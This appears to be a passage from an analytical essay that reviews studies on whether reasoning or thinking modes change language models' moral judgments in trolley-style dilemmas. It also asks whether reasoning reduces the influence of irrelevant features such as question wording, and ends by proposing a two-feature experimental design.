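Samway and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar ordinary models that they had told to reason first. The reasoning models favoured the larger group more in all six pairs. Their reasons were more consequentialist in five pairs, but DeepSeek-R1's were slightly less so than DeepSeek-V3's (0.05 against 0.09). The largest difference was between Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. That version scored 0.26 on how consequentialist its reasons were, against −0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.87 on its tendency to favour the larger group, against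 0.58.

When ordinary models reason before choosing, their stated reasons are less consequentialist than the explanations they would have given afterwards. When developers train models to reason at length, the reasons become more consequentialist again. These findings are compatible because they compare reasoning traces with different things, but together they show that more reasoning doesn't always make stated reasons more consequentialist. The findings about choices are more consistent, since both kinds of reasoning were associated with saving more people.

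That finding provides little evidence about the footbridge case. In these dilemmas the car will kill someone whatever the model chooses, and nobody's body is used to stop it. A deontologist can favour saving the larger group in such cases, as most do when the trolley can be diverted. The dilemmas therefore resemble the switch case, where Himmelreich's reasoning models also gave consistent answers in favour of saving more people.

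### The default that reasoning would have to change

Other models show the same contrast between the switch and the footbridge that most people do. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small and medium-sized models on 90 dilemmas, with and without an explicit ranking of moral priorities to follow. All ten pulled the switch in more than 90% of runs. Nine declined to push someone off the footbridge in more than half of runs, even when the instructions ranked reducing human harm first and so required the push. Most were just as unlikely to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat, or to kill one healthy patient so that five others could have his organs.

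Singh and colleagues call this a "deontological default". They compared each model's unguided choices with several rankings of priorities, and for nine of the ten models the best match was a ranking that put avoiding direct physical harm above reducing total harm. But they warn that scores for different rankings aren't comparable, partly because safety training makes some rankings easier to satisfy. The contrast between the switch and the push is better evidence of the default than the match with a ranking. Refusals, which the researchers counted as doing nothing, are unlikely to explain the contrast, because nine of the models refused fewer than 2.6% of prompts.

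They attribute the default to safety training, which teaches models to avoid text that resembles approval of harm. This is plausible, though they didn't compare the same models before and after safety training. If they're right, the models' reluctance to push has a different source from people's, which Greene traces to violence having usually turned out badly for them.

*CORDA* shows that models reject the push by default, but it doesn't test whether reasoning weakens that default. It records which action a model picks, and the answer format puts the action before the justification.

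### Reasoning under different instructions

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few experiments that switched reasoning on and off within the same model, and the direction of the change depended on the instructions. Models drove tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used two units of fuel. One briefing said that the team's score depended on crops, teamwork and the model's "morality", without defining the term. A neutral briefing left morality out. Neither mentioned animals. The table gives the share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal.

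| Model | Briefing | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Moral | 4.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Neutral | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Moral | 5.4% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | Neutral | 91.0% | 98.3% |

With reasoning, most of the animals were spared, but only when the briefing mentioned morality. Under the moral briefing, Haiku 4.5 noted in its trace that a pig is a living creature and that a genuinely moral agent would avoid hitting it. Under the neutral briefing, at the same point in the game, it described the pig as "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free".

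More thinking also led some models to drive over fewer animals under the moral briefing. When Brazilek and colleagues raised Haiku 4.5's thinking limit from 1,024 to 8,000 tokens, the share of animals it drove over fell from 8.3% to 2.7%. Claude Sonnet 5's share fell from 20.3% at low effort to 10.2% at high effort, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at 0.6%. The effect of the moral briefing was fragile. Adding four lines about how the tractor works, with no mention of animals, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share from about 4% to 39%.

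These results don't favor either theory. A consequentialist could swerve because the pig's death is worse than the loss of a little fuel, and a deontologist because killing it for convenience is wrong. The reasoning in the neutral trace covers only outcomes, as a consequentialist's would, but it leaves out the outcome for the pig. When reasoning, the model seems to have applied whatever standard of success was in the briefing. Something similar may have happened in the footbridge case, where Himmelreich's full description states that pushing will save five people and the original wording doesn't.

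Thinking can also make models more likely to choose between patients at random, which sounds fair. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of seven model families in healthcare decisions, models chose at random 88.0% of the time with thinking on and 81.5% with it off. Two families account for most of the change. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, for instance, picked one particular patient in 32.8% of cases without thinking and 1.7% with it. Samway's scheme counts a preference for random choice as deontological. The result isn't evidence for a consequentialist shift, but it isn't clear evidence against one either, because a consequentialist could also accept a coin toss if both patients would benefit equally.

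### When models deliberate together

Discussion is another way to add deliberation, and it produced a result closer to Greene's prediction. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good. Each model first rated the dilemmas alone, and then two or three copies of it discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree.

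All six models gave higher ratings in groups than alone on personal dilemmas like the footbridge, though for GPT-4.1 the rise was significant only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly on impersonal dilemmas like the switch. On personal dilemmas, the estimated odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in a group as alone (a log-odds effect of 0.594).

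The researchers also told the models to reflect when they were alone, and two of the six were reasoning models, so this is not a comparison between instant and reasoned verdicts. A group discussion adds pressure to agree as well as more argument, and the instructions asked the copies to work towards a shared judgment. Greene would expect more deliberation to produce this pattern, but conformity could have contributed to it.

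Keshmirian and colleagues also asked why the ratings rose. Earlier research that they cite attributes the same shift in human groups to greater sensitivity to consequences. They report that the explanation varied among the models: some gave less weight to norms, and others became more impartial between strangers and acquaintances. Their evidence on impartiality is hard to interpret, because the text reports an overall increase while the table shows negative estimates for five of the six models. They also found that groups of Llama 3.3 copies became more favourable to some actions with the worst overall results, which a consequentialist would not do.

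The CNI model, with its parameters for consequences (C), norms (N) and inaction (I), shows why the explanation matters. Take the earlier values of C = 0.20, N = 0.40 and I = 0.48, which gave an approval rate of 0.45 for footbridge-like cases. If N falls to 0.20 and nothing else changes, the approval rate becomes

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.52 ≈ 0.53.

If N stays at 0.40 and C rises to 0.32 instead, it becomes

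0.32 + 0.68 × 0.60 × 0.52 ≈ 0.53.

In the first case the model now gives less weight to a norm against killing, while in the second it responds more to how many people survive. A researcher who looked only at footbridge-like cases would see the same increase in both and might call both models more utilitarian.

### Reasoning or training?

Comparisons between different models have a further problem. Two models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in much more than whether they write a trace. They may differ in size, in the text they learned from, and in the training that makes them helpful and cautious. Let A be an ordinary model and B a reasoning model, and let Y be the share of "yes" answers. Then

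Y(B with trace) − Y(A) = [Y(B with trace) − Y(B without trace)] + [Y(B without trace) − Y(A)].

The first bracket is the effect of reasoning, and the second is the effect of everything else that distinguishes the two models. On the described footbridge case, o3-mini and GPT-4o differed by 71 points in total. Reasoning added only 11 of those points if o3-mini would have said "yes" in 60% of runs without a reasoning trace, but 66 if it would have said "yes" in 5%. Himmelreich had no results for o3-mini without reasoning, so we can't separate the two effects using his data.

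The second bracket can be large. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which both answer without reasoning, differed by 92 points on whether the push is permissible. On the same question, o3 and o3-mini, which both reasoned, differed by 44 points.

o1-mini, the model that started the discussion, may also have been unusual. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* measured how much various features of a group raised the chance that a model would spare it in a car accident. For o1-mini, the effect of a group's size was close to 1, the largest possible value. The full-sized o1, which also reasons, broadly followed the same pattern as GPT-4o. The study suggests that model size explains such differences. If Pfeffer and colleagues had tested o1 instead of o1-mini, they might have found a much smaller shift towards consequentialist verdicts.

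Training can also shift moral answers when the request for reasoning stays the same. Samway and colleagues compared four models before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers raters preferred. After training, all four favoured the larger group more. The stated reasons became more deontological in the three larger models and more consequentialist in the smallest.

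A fairer comparison changes the reasoning but keeps the network the same. Two of Samway's six pairs do this, because Qwen3's thinking mode can be turned on or off. In both pairs, thinking made the reasons more consequentialist, from −0.23 to −0.01 in one and from −0.04 to 0.13 in the other. It raised the tendency to favour the larger group only slightly, since that was already at 0.92 or above. However, the version with thinking off also reasoned step by step before choosing, so the comparison is between two kinds of reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* compares instant and thinking answers within each of five networks, which removes most of the confound.

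The evidence for a consequentialist shift is therefore thin. Longer reasoning is often associated with saving more people when there is no reason not to save them. In the footbridge case, where consequentialist and deontological ethics conflict, the best evidence for a shift comes from two discontinued lines of comparison between models, which used only one wording of the dilemma, and from groups of models under pressure to agree.

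### Why a shift would not be an improvement

Even if a well-controlled experiment found that reasoning makes models approve of the push, calling the change an improvement would assume that pushing is right, just as calling an instant "no" a failed shortcut does. Someone who already trusts reasoning could take the change as support for pushing, but couldn't then also use it as evidence that reasoning helps.

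A model can also reach a consequentialist verdict through poor consequentialist reasoning, or none at all, as Kahane argues people can. In one *CORDA* case, a fire threatens four prototype robots, which a model can save by pushing a maintenance worker off a ledge. Singh and colleagues told the model Command-R 7B to prioritise preventing harm to humans over preventing harm to robots. It still chose to kill the worker to save them, and appealed to good results by explaining that the robots could help rescue people in future.

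Himmelreich raises a different worry about models that approve of the switch nearly every time. He calls this a utilitarian default and contrasts it with genuine reasoning, which would respond to the features of the case. He also cites research by Kahane and colleagues in which people's apparently utilitarian answers were associated with self-centred or even antisocial attitudes, not with impartial concern.

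An experimenter could test for this by changing the consequences. Suppose the man's body has only a one-in-ten chance of stopping the trolley. Pushing him then leads to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 expected deaths, compared with 5 if nobody acts, so a consequentialist who counts deaths should refuse. If o3-mini still approved in 71% of runs, its approval would not depend on how many people were likely to die. Similarly, if a model refuses to push because the man has a right not to be used, its answer should change when he asks for help in jumping.

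## Whether reasoning removes the influence of morally irrelevant features

A model that still approves of the push when the man's body probably won't stop the trolley is ignoring a morally relevant fact. A model's verdicts can also depend on morally irrelevant features, such as the wording of a question. For example, a model might answer "no" when a user asks whether to push the man, and "no" again when the user asks whether to leave him where he is. The choice is the same, but the model has advised against both options. If reasoning made a model's verdicts less sensitive to changes like this, that would be a reason to trust its reasoned answers.

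Berker's objection to Greene doesn't count against this reason, because the test, like the argument from morally irrelevant factors, concerns what a verdict responds to rather than how it arose. The test also has an explicit moral premise, that the wording of a question shouldn't affect the answer, and anyone who disagrees can say why. An experiment can then measure how much the wording affects instant and reasoned verdicts.

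### What sways quick answers

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with human participants. One test used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, with the question worded in opposite ways. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who is on an important call when a roommate needs help. A model may answer "no" whether it is asked about leaving the call or staying on it. The average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models.

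The models also favoured doing nothing, a tendency that psychologists call omission bias. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it didn't. This bias is harder to call a mistake than the preference for "no". Nobody thinks the word "no" carries moral weight, but many deontologists think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so whether an option requires action can matter morally.

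Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a further experiment on the source of both biases. The researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one trained as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases towards "no" and towards inaction.

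This suggests that the biases likely come from chatbot training, but a critic of instant verdicts would still have to show that reasoning reduces them. None of the four models has a thinking mode, so the experiments couldn't compare instant and reasoned verdicts from the same network.

Other irrelevant features have similar effects. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions are highly sensitive to small details, even to whether the options are labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models, using four dilemmas in which the people differed in protected attributes, the traits that discrimination law typically covers. All nine showed significant biases, but the direction varied with the model and the dilemma. Open-source models more strongly preferred marginalized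 groups.

### The same model with thinking on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* compares instant and reasoned verdicts from each of five models. Its author, Sai Sourabh Madur, wrote 100 scenarios. They include 15 trolley problems and similar cases, 25 cases based on Moral Foundations Theory, and 10 current controversies such as predictive policing. Another 20 are pairs of paraphrases, and 30 are triplets in which the same case features people of different nationality, race, gender or other traits.

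Each model answered each scenario three times with thinking on and three times with it off, which gave 2,963 usable answers. In both modes, the same prompt asked for a verdict, then a confidence rating, the name of the ethical framework the model was applying, and a short explanation. The table compares the majority answers in the two modes. A triplet counts as inconsistent if its three versions did not all get the same verdict.

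| Model | Reasoning tokens per answer | Verdict changed | Named framework changed | Consistent paraphrase pairs, off → on | Inconsistent triplets, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% | 10 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% | 9 → 9 | 2 → 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% | 10 → 9 | 3 → 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% | 10 → 10 | 2 → 1 |

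Thinking seldom changed a verdict, and some of the changes may be due to chance. A model's three answers to the same scenario sometimes differed even within one mode. Depending on the model and mode, the yes-or-no verdict varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the named framework varied on 4 to 22. To find out how many changes thinking caused, an experimenter would also have to run the instant mode twice and count the differences between the two runs.

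The models changed the framework they named more often than they changed their verdict, but they showed no general move towards consequentialism. DeepSeek labelled 43% of its answers utilitarian without thinking and 48% with it, while its deontological share rose from 46% to 47%. GPT-5.5 used both labels a little more often with thinking, and the other three models barely changed. None of these shifts was statistically significant, and a model's own label may not describe how it reached its answer.

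The paraphrase results don't support the idea that reasoning removes irrelevant influences. Across the five models, 48 of 50 pairs got matching verdicts without thinking and 46 of 50 with it. The models had little room to improve, and a difference of two pairs could easily be chance. The pairs were paraphrases rather than opposite questions, so they don't test for a bias towards "no".

The reasoning models Himmelreich tested gave more consistent answers than GPT-4o across wordings of the switch case, but models that approve nearly every time can be consistent without considering the morally relevant features.

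### Agreement between models

Madur also examined how often the models agreed with one another. With thinking off, all five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios but not on the other 21, which included the footbridge. On those 21, the average number of pairs of models that agreed, out of ten possible pairs, rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with thinking on. Agreement increased on ten scenarios, decreased on four and stayed the same on seven.

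A rank test on these changes gave p = 0.026, meaning differences at least this large would arise about 2.6% of the time if thinking had no effect. Madur acknowledges that this result would not be significant after correction for the roughly twenty comparisons in the study. On four of the 79 scenarios where the models had agreed, thinking led one model to disagree.

The study exaggerates the contrast by sorting the scenarios according to the instant answers. The models already agreed on 79 scenarios, so agreement there could not rise. Some of the original disagreement on the other 21 was probably chance, which tends to disappear when the models are asked again in any mode. The totals are more informative. The 21 disputed scenarios gained about 21 × 1.3 ≈ 27 agreeing pairs. In four of the other 79, one model out of five dissented, which removed four agreeing pairs each time, or 16 in all. The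 net gain is about 11 pairs out of 1,000.

Greater agreement among models wouldn't show that they had stopped responding to irrelevant features. Five models could agree because they all ignored a patient's wishes.

### How much four triplets can show

The triplets provide the study's most direct evidence that reasoning helps. Inconsistency fell in three models, including from 0.30 to 0.10 in DeepSeek, and rose in none. Madur concludes that thinking mode is "a defensible default" where fairness matters. But there were only ten triplets, so DeepSeek went from three inconsistent triplets without thinking to one with it.

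An exact paired test shows how weak this evidence is. It uses only the triplets that changed between modes. If thinking has no effect, each change is equally likely to be an improvement or a deterioration, like the toss of a fair coin. Suppose that only two of DeepSeek's triplets changed, and both became consistent. The probability that two changes would go in the same direction, whichever it was, is

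p = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5.

So if thinking had no effect, two changes would still match half the time. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each improved on one triplet, which brings the total to four changes in the same direction. If those are the only changes, then

p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

This is the lowest p consistent with the counts, since p would be higher if other triplets had changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. The calculation treats the four changes as independent, but all the models answered the same ten triplets, so one oddly written triplet could have produced several of the changes. Even if the changes were independent, it would take six in the same direction to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03.

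The study has other limits. Madur, a former Meta employee, worked alone without an institution and didn't have ethicists check the scenarios. Three answers per scenario are enough for a majority vote but leave a lot of uncertainty. The amount of reasoning in the "thinking" setting also varied widely between models. Claude used 33 reasoning tokens per answer, roughly two short sentences, and Qwen used 80 times as many. Claude's verdicts may have changed so little because it hardly reasoned, but Gemini used 532 tokens and its verdicts were just as stable, so length isn't the whole explanation. Gemini's "instant" setting also allowed a minimal amount of thinking.

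### When the feature isn't clearly irrelevant

The traits in the triplets include criminal history and age, which aren't always morally irrelevant. A criminal record shouldn't affect whether a doctor treats someone's broken leg, but it may matter when a school is hiring. A hospital with one ventilator might reasonably consider how many years each patient could gain, which is affected by age.

In one triplet of cases, a parent takes food from a supermarket without paying. The first parent is unemployed, and the children haven't eaten for two days. The second is working-class, and their pay is late. The third is a middle-class professional who simply doesn't pay. When it answered without reasoning first, DeepSeek excused the first two parents and condemned the professional. The study counts this as inconsistent, but the parents differ in need as well as in social class, and need is a good reason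 to judge them differently.

This triplet probably accounts for all the inconsistency that remained with thinking on. Madur lists the scenarios on which the models disagreed in each mode, and none is a version of the theft case. So all five models seem to have excused the two needy parents and condemned the professional in both modes, which would give each model one inconsistent triplet. If so, thinking removed every inconsistency except the justified one. That is a better result than the averages suggest, although it still depends on four changes. The measure would have given a better score to a model that condemned all three parents, even though its judgment would have been worse.

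*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues, about bias in general, that anyone correcting a model's biases has to decide which ones it should keep, because people's mental shortcuts often lead to good decisions.

### Added details that might matter

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how models respond to details whose relevance is open to dispute. They used 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang holds hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them. The researchers then added one of three kinds of detail. Some versions spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, some vividly described the victims' suffering, and some replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. They measured the effect of a detail as

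shift = P(break the rule | case with detail) − P(break the rule | original case).

With reasoning off, nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule in response to benefits, suffering or close relationships, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey on 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people shifted most for close relationships (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and benefits (8.3). Most models responded most strongly to the stated benefits instead.

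The researchers repeated the test on two models with reasoning on. The table gives the average shift in percentage points.

| Model | Added detail | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Benefit spelled out | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | Suffering described | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | Close relationship | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Benefit spelled out | 17.5 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Suffering described | 6.8 | 6.3 |
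| Qwen3-8B | Close relationship | 6.1 | 5.1 |

Five of the six shifts got smaller, but only one changed by more than 1.4 points. If descriptions of terrified screams are an emotional distraction, reasoning did little to remove their influence. Greene might have expected reasoning to have a larger effect, because the victims' screams appeal to emotion.

But the details may be relevant. A description of suffering can tell the reader how bad the harm is. Königs raised the dispute over whether it matters that a victim is family with his example of a child on the side track. Someone who thinks family ties matter would be glad that reasoning didn't erase their effect. Sauter and Schirmer didn't vary a clearly irrelevant detail as a control, so their results can't show whether reasoning distinguishes relevant details from irrelevant ones.

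The largest change in the table is also hard to interpret. The researchers' instructions for writing the expanded cases kept the core outcomes fixed, so a model that reasoned well might infer the benefit from the original case. Its verdict on that case should then move towards its verdict on the expanded one. But reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's willingness to break the rule by only 0.3 points in the original cases, and lowered it by 5.4 points when the text stated the benefit. Reasoning apparently made the model give less weight to a stated benefit without making it better at inferring an unstated one.

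A model can become less sensitive to context without reasoning at all, and so without working out that the contextual details are irrelevant. Sauter and Schirmer steered Llama-3.1-8B by adjusting its internal numbers. This could reduce the shifts to around zero or below, but it lowered the model's scores on general tests by 1 to 3 percentage points.

### A test with two features

A better test would use a single case, such as the hospital case, and vary one feature that shouldn't matter and one that should. The irrelevant feature is whether the wife's opinion or the program's forecast comes first on a form. The order might carry information if the user had chosen it, so the form should include a note that a computer picked the order at random. The relevant feature is the program's accuracy in tests on decisions to end treatment, which is no better than guessing in some versions and 95% in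 others. A consequentialist and a deontologist can agree that this accuracy matters, because both have reason to care about what the patient would have wanted.

Two features with two settings each give four versions of the case. An experimenter would put each version to the same model many times, with thinking on and off. Let Y be the share of answers that side with the wife. Then

order effect = ½ [(Y(wife first, poor record) − Y(program first, poor record)) + (Y(wife first, good record) − Y(program first, good record))],

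record effect = ½ [(Y(wife first, poor record) − Y(wife first, good record)) + (Y(program first, poor record) − Y(program first, good record))].

The invented figures below show an instant result and two possible results with thinking on.

| | Wife first, poor record | Program first, poor record | Wife first, good record | Program first, good record | Order effect | Record effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
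| Instant | 90% | 60% | 70% | 40% | 30 | 20 |
| Thinking, result A | 85% | 80% | 30% | 25% | 5 | 55 |
| Thinking, result B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

Only result A would be a reason to trust the reasoned verdict more. The order still has a small effect, but the verdict depends much more on what the patient probably wanted. In result B, the model's verdict favors the wife 95% of the time even when the program is known to be accurate, so it has become consistent by ignoring the evidence. An experimenter who varied only the order would still prefer result B, because the order effect has disappeared completely.

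With 100 answers to each version, the standard error of each effect would be at most 5 points, so a fall in the order effect from 30 to 5 would be easy to detect. But this would be evidence about only one case, so the experimenter would need many different cases, each with its own pair of features. If reasoning reduced the effect of the irrelevant feature in 35 of 50 independent cases and increased it in the other 15, the same kind of exact test would give a p-value of about 0.007. The record effect, or its counterpart in the other cases, would also have to stay the same or grow.

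The experimenter should choose the features and state which ones are morally relevant before seeing any answers. Otherwise, the experimenter might call a feature relevant because reasoning preserved its effect. People with different ethical views should check these choices, and the experimenter should leave out cases about age or family ties unless the checkers agree about them. Testing each model with several limits on its reasoning would also avoid repeating the comparison between 33 tokens and 2,639.

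### Finding the features in the first place

Even this test would be easier for the model than real life usually is, because a short case contains little besides the features that matter. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluated language models' moral competence between 2020 and 2025. Almost all of them used scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. The researchers compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the rest. By their count, only one paper required models to find the relevant details in a raw stream of information.

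They also found that no paper in the survey had investigated whether a model's verdicts were actually based on its justifications. They recommend judging models partly by whether they treat morally similar situations alike, since reasonable people often disagree about the correct verdict. The two-feature test does this without an answer key, but it doesn't measure the ability to notice what is relevant, which Snoswell and colleagues call moral sensitivity.

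Reasoning could plausibly affect which facts a model notices more than how it weighs them. In a long conversation about the hospital case, the user might mention the program's test results once, between complaints about parking and a story about the couple's wedding. A model that answers immediately may miss the results. A model that reasons first has a chance to find and use them, but it could also dwell on the wedding and give that story more influence than it would have had in an instant verdict.

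An experimenter could measure this by putting the same four versions of the case inside a twenty-page conversation and recalculating both effects. If the record effect fell sharply in the instant verdicts but held steady in the reasoned ones, reasoning would be helping the model take relevant details into account. If the order effect also grew in the reasoned verdicts, reasoning would be bringing in irrelevant details as well.
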